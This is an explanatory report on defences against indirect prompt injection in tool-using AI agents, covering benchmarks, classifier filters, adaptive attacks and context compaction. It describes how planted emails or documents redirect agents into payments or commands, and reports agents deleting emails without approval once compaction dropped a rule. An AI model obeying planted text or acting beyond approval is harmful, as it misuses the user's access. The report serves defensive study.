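# Controls against indirect prompt injection in AI agents: context limits, schema validation, gated memory writes and namespace-scoped retrieval

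## How untrusted text becomes an instruction

In an indirect prompt injection attack, instructions placed in content that an AI agent reads change what the agent does. An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as an email client or a payment system, and reads their results in a loop until it finishes a task. Strangers write much of the text those tools return, and if a web page, email or shared document contains an instruction addressed to the model, the model may follow it using whatever access its user has given it.

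Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier research had mostly studied direct prompt injection, in which a user types a request that overrides the developer's instructions. In an indirect attack, someone else leaves text where the application is likely to fetch it, such as on a web page or in an email, without needing access to the victim's system. Greshake and colleagues tested this on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own GPT-4 applications, and showed that fetched text could change what an application did and which other services it called. They also noted that an injection copied into an application's memory could persist from one session to the next.

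An AI assistant in a company's accounts department might read emails from suppliers, keep notes on each supplier, search a document store that several departments share, and prepare payments. An email could arrive with new bank details for a regular supplier, but for an account that belongs to a fraudster.

### The agent loop

The user asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices. Ordinary software around the model adds this request to the context window, which is all the text the model is given when it chooses its next step. The window already contains the developer's instructions and a description of each tool. The model then chooses an action, such as searching the inbox. The software runs the search, appends the emails it finds to the context window, and calls the model again on the longer text. This cycle repeats until the model chooses to stop.

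Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write the rule as

cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ

where cₖ is the context after round k, τₖ is the turn just finished (the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's result), and ⊕ means appending. The model's next choice depends on the whole of cₖ. Nothing in the rule treats the tool's result differently from the user's request. By the second round the fraudster's email sits a few lines below the instruction to pay the invoices, in the same stream of text, and the model chooses with both in view.

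The rule also has no step that removes anything. An instruction injected in the first round is still in the context in the fifth, and the model rereads it before every choice in between. Wen and colleagues ran an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, and sorted the attacks by the round in which the injected text first appeared. In runs of four rounds, attacks that arrived in round one succeeded 60.53% of the time, against 15.38% for round two, 5.88% for round three and none for round four. Part of this decline may come from grouping runs by length, because an attack that arrives with the last tool result usually needs another tool call to succeed, which would make the run longer. In runs of three rounds, the drop from the first round to the second was also much smaller, from 40.26% to 35.00%. Earlier injections do seem to succeed more often, but these figures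 don't establish how much more.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is an earlier example of this confusion. Websites send commands to their databases in SQL, and many early sites built each command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor had typed into a form. A visitor who typed the right characters could end the data early and start a new command. Engineers prevented this with parameterised queries, in which the developer writes a query with placeholders and the database parses it before inserting the visitor's input. The input can't change the query's structure, so the database treats it as a value whatever characters it contains.

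Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, place prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. In all of them, one channel carries both control and data, with no structural boundary between the two. The researchers conclude that where engineers have solved such vulnerabilities, they succeeded by fixing the structure rather than by recognising malicious input.

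Parameterised queries work because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser separate code from values. Natural language has no such boundary between instructions and data. "Please send the March figures" is an instruction when the user types it, but content to report when it appears in an email the user wants summarised. Developers can wrap untrusted text in markers, and some train models to follow only text in the user's slot, but models learn to follow these markers through training, and no parser enforces them. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and others in which models did not keep a usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one.

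A second difference would remain even if someone found a perfect marker. An email often should change what an agent does, whereas a value in a database query never needs to change what the query does. In one ordinary AgentDojo task, the agent has to pay a bill whose details are in a text file, so it must use the file's contents to determine where the money goes. The accounts assistant faces the same problem every day because honest suppliers send invoices and, occasionally, new bank details.

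Narisetty and colleagues therefore conclude that something outside the model has to separate instructions from data. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the measurements they cite can support, because those cover particular models, and newer models resist injected instructions far better. But injections still sometimes succeed against newer models, so they don't guarantee the separation as a parameterised query does.

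### Four places where a stranger's text gains influence

Untrusted data is any text that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered. Narisetty and colleagues include retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, files and emails. They also include saved memory and the earlier outputs of other agents, although both look like the agent's own text. Even the user's own message may be untrusted, because people paste in text from elsewhere.

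Such text can gain influence over an agent at four places, and a different control acts at each.

- Entry into the context. A tool returns the supplier's email and the software appends it in full. Context limits keep raw untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.
- Handover from one component to another. A model that reads invoices passes its findings to the component that prepares the payment. Schema validation checks each such message against a schema, a declaration made in advance of which fields the message may contain and which type of value each may hold.
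- Storage in memory. The assistant writes the new account number into its notes, and next month's session reads it as an established fact. A write gate decides whether a proposed record may enter persistent memory, the records an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones.
- Retrieval from a store. A search for the supplier's bank details brings back a document that somebody in another department uploaded. Namespace-scoped retrieval confines the search to a labelled partition of the store, such as one user's or one project's records.

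One email can pass through all four places. The assistant reads it, passes a summary to another component, saves a note to memory, and files a copy in the shared store, where a colleague's assistant later retrieves it. Developers can also put a classifier filter, a model that scores text for signs of injection, in front of any of these places, or check the agent's actions just before they take effect.

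### Commands and false facts

The fraudster can write two different kinds of email. One orders the assistant to do something, such as make a transfer that nobody in the company asked for. The other says that the supplier has changed banks and gives the new account number, in the words an honest supplier would use and without any order to the assistant.

Only the email that contains an instruction is prompt injection in the strict sense, but the plain email may do just as much damage. The assistant opens the right invoice, calls the right tool and pays the right amount, all as the user asked, but the money goes to the wrong account. Wen and colleagues make a related distinction between two outcomes of an attack. In control-flow manipulation, the injected text changes which tools the agent calls. In data-flow manipulation, it corrupts the data the agent relies on, and therefore the arguments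 of a tool call that the agent would have made anyway. These two outcomes don't correspond exactly to the two emails, because an injected instruction can also be designed to corrupt an argument.

Several of the controls stop only commands, not false facts. A schema that accepts only an account number will block an instruction written in prose, but it will accept a fraudster's account number because its format is valid. To catch the false fact, a control has to check where the number came from or compare it with a source the fraudster could not have written.

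### How researchers measure the attack

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An agent can reach a rate of zero by refusing every task, so researchers also report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that much of the later evidence relies on. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools and made-up data. Each setting has a list of user tasks and a list of attacker's goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack has 21 and 5, travel has 20 and 7, and banking has 16 and 9, for a total of 97 tasks and 629 test cases. The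 attacker's text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email.

After each run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They also record utility under attack, the share of test cases in which the agent finishes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects during an attack. This measure also captures attacks that disrupt the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal.

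The AgentDojo scores from 2024 are out of date, and even the best model then completed fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attacker present. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues suggest is because weak models often obeyed the injection but failed to carry it out. This still matters when interpreting results, since a low attack success rate can reflect a model's lack of ability. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's check for this, which gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user task to see whether it can do it at all. By then the benchmark had grown to more than 900 pairs of task and attack. It remains in regular use, for instance in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which covers 13 models from six providers.

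A static test uses attacks fixed in advance, while in an adaptive test the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, and they designed the AgentDojo benchmark so that others could add new attacks. Narisetty and colleagues complain that the headline figures for most defences still come from AgentDojo's fixed set. They cite a study in which Nasr and others attacked twelve published defences adaptively. Most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

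The number of attempts matters too. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, gave way to 4.7% of single attacks in one set of tests. With ten attempts the attacker got through 33.6% of the time, and with a hundred attempts 63.0%. If every attempt had been an independent draw with a 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ

or 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for a hundred. The measured curve is flatter. The likeliest reason is that the scenarios differed, so that some gave way quickly and others held however often the attacker tried.

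These figures probably describe tool-using agents in general, although Narisetty and colleagues, who credit them to Anthropic, say they come from agentic coding, in which the agent writes and runs software. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the same three numbers to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan and does not mention coding. The system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, lists a Gray Swan benchmark under tool use and has a separate heading for coding.

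### How often current models obey

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attempts in the company's own test of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its attack arena, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, even with OpenAI's safeguards switched on.

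Repeated attempts explain part of the gap, since a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt adds up to at most about 3% over 15 attempts. The rest presumably comes from differences between the attacks. OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and the company also trained Astra against an automated attacker of that kind, so the test was similar to the model's training. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside OpenAI. The 8.5% figure is therefore more informative, although it too comes from a fixed set of attacks.

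Anthropic's models do better on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder reported the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, and the table compares them with OpenAI's.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts (Gray Swan) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
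| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The ranking between the two companies is somewhat uncertain because each published its own results, and the attack sets and safeguards may have differed. The steep trend within each company is easier to trust. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the model's system card again has a section on prompt injection.

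A model's vulnerability also varies widely between settings, so a result from one setting can badly misrepresent the risk in another. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed every time in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

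Safeguards around the model have made the most visible difference in browsers. In Anthropic's browser tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% after the company added its improved safeguards. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.8, in May 2026, are 31.5% per attempt without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The attacker and the test environments may have changed between the two tests, so the higher rate without safeguards doesn't establish that Opus 4.8 was the weaker model. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Attackers don't choose at random, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what agents encounter, zero out of 129 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

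None of these percentages is the chance that a given company will suffer a breach, a point TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes about OpenAI's numbers. That chance depends on how many people attack, how often they can try, and what the agent can access. Attackers can try the accounts assistant many times, since anyone with its email address can keep writing to it.

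The tests also count only obeyed instructions. OpenAI's indirect test and Gray Swan's benchmark both measure whether instructions hidden in outside content can redirect the agent, and AgentDojo likewise phrases each attacker's goal as an instruction. A model that scored 100% on all of these tests could still pay a fraudster whose email states a false account number, because the email contains no instruction for the model to resist.

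## Filtering untrusted text with a classifier

A classifier filter scores each tool result for signs of prompt injection before it enters the context window, and blocks any result that scores too high. It is the easiest control to add to an agent because the developer doesn't have to change the agent or retrain its model. For the accounts assistant, the filter would check every supplier's email before it reached the model.

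Most of these filters are small language models trained on examples of harmless and injected text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of them, with between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, much smaller than the models that run agents. The filter gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the surrounding software compares that score with a threshold, often 0.5. Some developers instead ask a general-purpose language model whether the text contains an injection and use the probability of a "yes" as the score.

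The threshold determines both the filter's recall, which is the share of injected texts it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, and recall can fall sharply. In one of Liu's tests, PIGuard, an open filter from 2025, caught nearly three-quarters of the injected tool results at its default threshold, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless ones. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

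Developers often summarise a filter's performance with the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on the filter's threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen injected text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so an AUC of 1 means that every injected text outscored every harmless one. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found that a filter with a perfect AUC can still miss most attacks. They tested Attention Tracker, which looks for injections in a language model's attention patterns, on two sets of texts. Its AUC was 1.00 on both, and at its working threshold it raised no false alarms. It missed no attacks in the first set but 69% of those in the second, which Jia and colleagues had built from exam questions.

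A different threshold would have separated the exam questions almost perfectly, but whoever deploys a filter has to choose the threshold before knowing what the attacks or the harmless texts will look like. Meta's first Prompt Guard made the opposite error in the same tests. It caught every attack but flagged 89% of the harmless texts in one set and 84% in the other.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents, and 100 of them carry an injection. The company's filter has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which is better than any of Liu's fifteen filters managed on AgentDojo. It flags 99 of the 100 injections. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless documents, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

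99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

or about one in a hundred. If somebody spent a minute on each alarm, they would work for 168 hours to find the 99 injections.

More generally, if a fraction π of documents carry an injection, r is the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of real alarms is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When injections are very rare (a tiny π), the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false positive rate, f. Perfect recall would add only one true alarm to the 99. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 harmless documents.

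This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because a large share of their data is attacks. Liu's main AgentDojo set has 432 injected tool results and 585 harmless ones. The same imaginary filter would raise about 428 true alarms and 6 false ones there, so almost 99% of its alarms would be real. The figure of 100 in a million is only an illustration, and an inbox under deliberate attack could receive a far higher proportion. If one document in a hundred carried an injection, half of the alarms would be real.

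Published tests are also too small to show that a filter reaches the false-alarm rate it would need. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of 1,533 harmless tool results from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Even if those results were a random sample of what an agent reads, the true rate could still be around 0.2%, or about 2,000 false alarms per million documents.

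### A hundred attempts

The imaginary filter misses 1% of injections. If attempts were independent, as in the earlier calculation for Opus 4.5, the chance of at least one miss in a hundred would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attack that gets past the filter succeeds only if the model also follows the injected instructions. But an attacker who can email the accounts assistant every day needs this to happen only once.

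Treating attempts as independent is only an approximation. A filter normally gives the same text the same score, so sending one email a hundred times amounts to a single attempt. Slightly different versions tend to get similar scores, so the filter catches nearly every version of some attacks and misses many versions of others. However, an attacker who can see which attempts worked may succeed more often than independence would predict.

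Figures in Anthropic's July 2026 system card show the clustering. In its coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's filters (which the company calls probes) turned on, 2.09% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking succeeded. If each attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. It did so in only 15, where about 5.6% of attempts succeeded on average, and it failed all 200 times in each of the other 25. These rates measure complete attacks rather than misses by the filter, but they suggest that the 63% would poorly describe any particular agent, whose risk could be close to zero or close to 100%.

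### The cost in finished tasks

A false alarm can end an agent's task. Wen and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They ran the agent undefended and then with each of two open filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% |
| ProtectAI | 40.64% | 23.98% | 6.84% |
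| PIGuard | 43.33% | 16.38% | 0.85% |

PIGuard stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent's benign utility fell by about a third. ProtectAI reduced benign utility slightly more and stopped fewer attacks. Utility under attack was worse still. With PIGuard in place, at least 82% of the attacked runs accomplished neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the accounts department.

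The loss of tool results lowers utility and probably also explains part of the fall in attack success, because an agent without those results can't do much for an attacker either.

To find where the false alarms come from, Liu replayed the sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo provides as the solution to each task, with no attacker and no language model. This produced 339 tool results that were certain to be harmless. PIGuard flagged at least one result in 59.8% of the tasks, and the second version of ProtectAI's classifier did so in 69.1%. PIGuard even flagged a short message confirming that a password had been updated, giving it the highest possible score.

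Those shares are higher than the losses Wen and colleagues measured, probably because Liu counts a task as blocked after a single flag. An agent can sometimes finish a task without one of its tool results, and the agent failed more than a third of the tasks even with no defense.

Many false positives come from the format of the text. The second version of ProtectAI's classifier flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results, which are structured records with field names. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught as many injections as before. A developer who tests a filter on ordinary prose will therefore learn little about how it behaves inside an agent.

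Newer filters do much better. In the table below, the second column gives the share of AgentDojo tasks with at least one false alarm at the default threshold. The other columns give the share of injections caught when the threshold is set for a 1% false alarm rate. BIPIA is an older benchmark that places injections in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

| Filter | Tasks with a false alarm | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
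|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The heavy losses in Wen and colleagues' comparison therefore came from particular filters and are no longer a fair estimate of the losses a good filter would cause. Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless texts used for the test, which makes all the filters look somewhat better than they are, but this can't explain differences this large.

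A good result on one benchmark is still weak evidence of a good result on another. PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its published training data, which includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, explains the gap. Liu found no overlap between the BIPIA attacks in the test and those in the training data, but both sets came from the same source and were placed in the same kinds of document.

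Training a classifier on the kind of document it will screen seems to help much more than training it on the attacks themselves. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu placed in τ-bench's tool results, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing one of those attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks is a small sample, but there is no sign that having the attacks in the training data helped. Horizon-Labs, which led on both agent benchmarks, was trained on structured tool results with planted instructions. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five main sources of that training data.

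False alarms are more predictable. Filters that raised many on AgentDojo generally raised many on τ-bench too, so a company can learn a good deal about a candidate filter's false alarms by running it on harmless results from its own tools, without needing any attack examples.

### Attackers who adapt

Liu describes the detection rates as upper bounds because all of the attacks were fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, including filters, and most of the defences failed. Jia and colleagues got a similar result with Attention Tracker, a filter that missed between 66% and 96% of the attacks adapted to it on the first set of texts and all of them on the exam questions, although these tests used only 50 and 25 cases.

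Those attackers had a great deal of information or computing power. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, which had a small budget and learned only whether its attempts had succeeded. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% in the static test to 28.0% in the adaptive one. Against ProtectAI it rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and against DataFilter, which removes suspicious passages instead of blocking the whole text, from 12.6% to 33.4%. PIGuard did much better than ProtectAI in the static test but worse in the adaptive one.

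The filters still reduced the attacker's success. The same attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time against the undefended agent, so PIGuard roughly halved that rate and ProtectAI cut it by more than two-thirds. But both filters also lowered benign utility by a quarter to a half on every model Ma and colleagues tested, so some of the protection may again come from agents getting less done. The attacker's success also depended on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more resistant, the adaptive attack's success rate against PIGuard was 4.6%.

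The success of an injection attack depends heavily on how much the user's request leaves to outside content. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks on this basis. When the user named the action and all its details, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard and succeeded 17.3% of the time. The rate was 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to the content, for instance by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. If the agent is supposed to take its tasks from a document, an injected task can look like any other entry, and a filter trained to spot instructions has little basis for telling them apart. The weekly invoice run falls between these cases, since the user tells the agent to pay but the agent takes the payees and amounts from the invoices.

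Some developers of newer filters have run their own adaptive tests. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor in which a language model checks text against explicit rules, and reports relatively low attack success in adaptive tests on one dataset. It attributes this to markers that show the monitor where the untrusted text begins and ends. These markers work only to the extent that the model follows them, so the result may not hold against a stronger attacker. The paper calls robustness to strong adaptive attacks highly challenging, and says leading defences aren't reliable even against non-adaptive attacks.

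Anthropic's tests are closer to a deployed product. In coding, Anthropic's probes cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% with extended thinking, and from 17.44% to 4.11% without. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so this is a weaker test than one where the attacker targets the current model and its filter together. In the computer-use tests, the model operates a graphical interface, and the attacker practised directly on the test cases. There, the probes cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from seven to eight.

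### Wording, authority and false facts

Better training data would probably fix some of these failures, but not all. A filter scores wording, but whether a request is an attack depends on who made it and what that person may ask for. A request to send a report to a new address can be routine from the user's manager and an attack from a stranger, even with the same wording.

A filter can take some context into account. Liu gave the user's request and each tool result to two general-purpose models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% false positive rate, the models caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the two agent benchmarks, below the best of the small filters. Liu tried only one wording of the question, and a better one might catch more. But the user's request doesn't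 establish what a sender has authority to ask, which depends on facts found in neither the request nor the tool result, such as who in the company may approve a payment.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. Rephrasing is less of a problem for a trained classifier, which can recognise phrasings that nobody put on a list. Liu's results suggest that it is still a problem, since the filters did well mainly on texts that resembled their training examples.

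A filter is also a model, so text can mislead it just as it can mislead the agent. Narisetty and colleagues make this point, citing guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers. A misled filter that only produces a score does less damage than a hijacked agent because it has no tools to misuse, but a wrong score can still let malicious text through to the agent.

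A false fact is harder to filter than an injected command because it contains no instruction to detect. A fraudster's email about new bank details may differ from an honest supplier's only in the account number. A company could train its filter to flag every change of bank details, but the filter would then stop honest suppliers' emails too, because the text doesn't show who owns the account. Filtering text before the assistant saves it to memory wouldn't solve this problem.

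OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with real attacks on its products. The most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates people by appearing trustworthy. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind because catching them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025 worked 50% of the time in testing.

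### One layer and an alarm

Filters remain attractive because a small classifier adds little computation to each tool result, and a developer can replace it with a better one without changing the agent. The best filters catch most known attacks with few false alarms, and many attackers will presumably reuse known attacks instead of developing new ones for each target.

A classifier's benefit depends on what the system does after a flag. Deleting the text or stopping the task makes every false alarm highly disruptive. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a milder response, in which its Gemini assistant can drop the suspicious email or file and answer from the rest. Anthropic's browser agent adjusts the model's behaviour when a classifier flags something, which should make a mistaken flag less disruptive. In browser tests of Opus 4.5,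 Anthropic's older safeguards reduced attack success only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the newer ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic had changed both the classifiers and the response to a flag, so the improvement can't be attributed to the classifiers alone.

A filter also works better when combined with a different kind of control. Anthropic's "auto mode" pairs the probes on incoming text with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In the July 2026 browser tests, attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode. Anthropic describes the two layers as failing independently. If so, two layers that each missed 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. But an attack that reads like ordinary business might well pass both, so the combined miss rate is likely to be higher.

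A filter can be useful even if it only logs its alarms, which doesn't stop any tasks. David C advises developers to log what the model reads and does, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, and the failed ones can give early warning. With one real alarm in a hundred, nobody could act on every alarm, but a burst of them about a single sender would be worth investigating. Some bursts would still be false, since a supplier whose invoices have an unusual format could set off the filter every week.

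None of the four institutions treats filtering as sufficient. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and in a 2026 article it argued for designs that limit the damage when an agent is misled. When Anthropic reported the 1.4% figure, it also wrote that "no browser agent is immune".

Google has perhaps invested most visibly in keeping its filters current. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how the company repeatedly catalogues newly discovered attacks, generates variants of them and retrains its classifiers on these examples. Because retraining takes time, Google first responds to urgent threats with fixed rules, such as requiring the user's confirmation or restricting which tools the agent may use in sequence.

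David C goes furthest in the National Cyber Security Centre's article, telling organisations to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection and to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain. The article puts more weight on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. It recommends a rule from a public discussion among developers that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is currently processing. Under that rule, a model reading a stranger's email could not make a payment, even if a filter had rated the email safe.

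## Limiting what enters the agent's context

Limiting an agent's context can mean three things. A length cap restricts how much text the context window holds. Removal deletes text from the window once the agent has used it. Isolation gives raw untrusted text to a separate model, so the agent choosing the actions never reads it.

### Length caps and automatic summaries

A length cap alone does little against prompt injection because an injection can be a single sentence. A cap of 2,000 words per tool result would still let a fraudster's 200-word email into the agent's context in full. A cap tight enough to keep that email out would also keep out legitimate invoices.

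A cap on the whole window also forces the software to drop something when the window fills up. Many long-running agents use compaction, in which a language model summarises the conversation so far and the summary replaces the original. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long runs, with agents often triggering it well before the window is full.

The summary may leave out the user's rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was told to suggest emails to delete but not to act until the user approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the rule. The experiment involved no attacker. The accounts assistant could similarly lose an instruction to ask before paying a new account.

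Compacting an agent's context into a summary can remove rules the agent is meant to follow, and a tighter limit on the summary's length can make this worse. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models that never broke a rule while it was in the context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. In a further test, Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15. The share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

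How often this happens in ordinary use is less clear. The compactors that Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of such rules on average, but most of those tests used fairly small models and placed the rule at the start of a very long conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions and found that about 81% of users' constraints survived. Compaction dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone, which matter most for security.

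Developers can largely fix this by storing the rules separately and adding them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues retained more than 90% of the rules this way, and Chen measured no violations with about 47 extra tokens (word fragments).

Whether an agent loses its rules when software shortens its context probably depends on which text the software drops. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest that the loss comes from rewriting the context rather than shortening it. They cite a coding study in which the agent solved as many tasks with old tool results replaced by short placeholders as it did with summaries, at lower cost. But one method that Wang and colleagues tested kept only the five most recent turns, without rewriting anything, and it lost practically every rule placed at the start. Placeholders work well because they remove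 old tool results, where most untrusted text is, and leave the user's messages alone.

Summaries can also carry an injection forward and make it look like an instruction from the user. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the summarising components of nine coding agents on conversations that contained planted text. In five of them, the summary presented that text as the user's instruction 87–100% of the time. This never happened in the other four, which, unlike the five, kept a separate record of who wrote each message when they passed the conversation to the summariser. In a live test of one of the five, the agent ran the attacker's command about half the time.

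Dabirsiaghi also tried a repair that uses ordinary code to check everything the summary attributes to the user against the messages the user sent. It caught 77% of the planted instructions and wrongly relabelled 2% of the legitimate content. Keeping the authorship record intact is the better solution because it removes the need to infer who wrote what. Shah and Kathrotia warn that if a summary takes the trust level of its least trusted source, one web page makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately.

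### Removing text after use

Under the accumulation rule described earlier, cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ, the agent rereads an injection before every later choice. If the software deletes the text after its first use, the injection has only one chance to work.

The figures from Wen and colleagues for undefended runs of four rounds give a rough idea of how much this could help. The model read a first-round injection before four further choices, including the choice to stop. If each reading had the same independent chance h of triggering the attack, the measured success rate of 60.53% would mean that

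1 − (1 − h)⁴ = 0.6053

which gives h ≈ 21%. Deleting the text after one reading would then cut the attack success rate by about two-thirds. But the same calculation predicts 50% for attacks that arrive in the second round and 37% for the third, and the measured rates were 15.38% and 5.88%. Rereading therefore can't explain the whole pattern, and the benefit of deletion could be much smaller than two-thirds.

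*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a way of removing text from the context called context minimisation, designed mainly for injections in the user's own message. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to manipulate it into offering a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the request from the context. The model writes its reply using the database results, without the customer's message in its context, so the message can't influence the wording or the price.

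Deleting an untrusted message from the context may not remove an injection, because text the model wrote while it could read the message can still carry it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues show this with a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms and sends the summary to a database or a doctor. The software deletes the patient's message before the model writes its answer but keeps the summary, which may repeat the injected text. A stronger version also deletes the summary from the context. The answer then can't respond to anything the patient said, and an injection can still distort the summary that the doctor receives.

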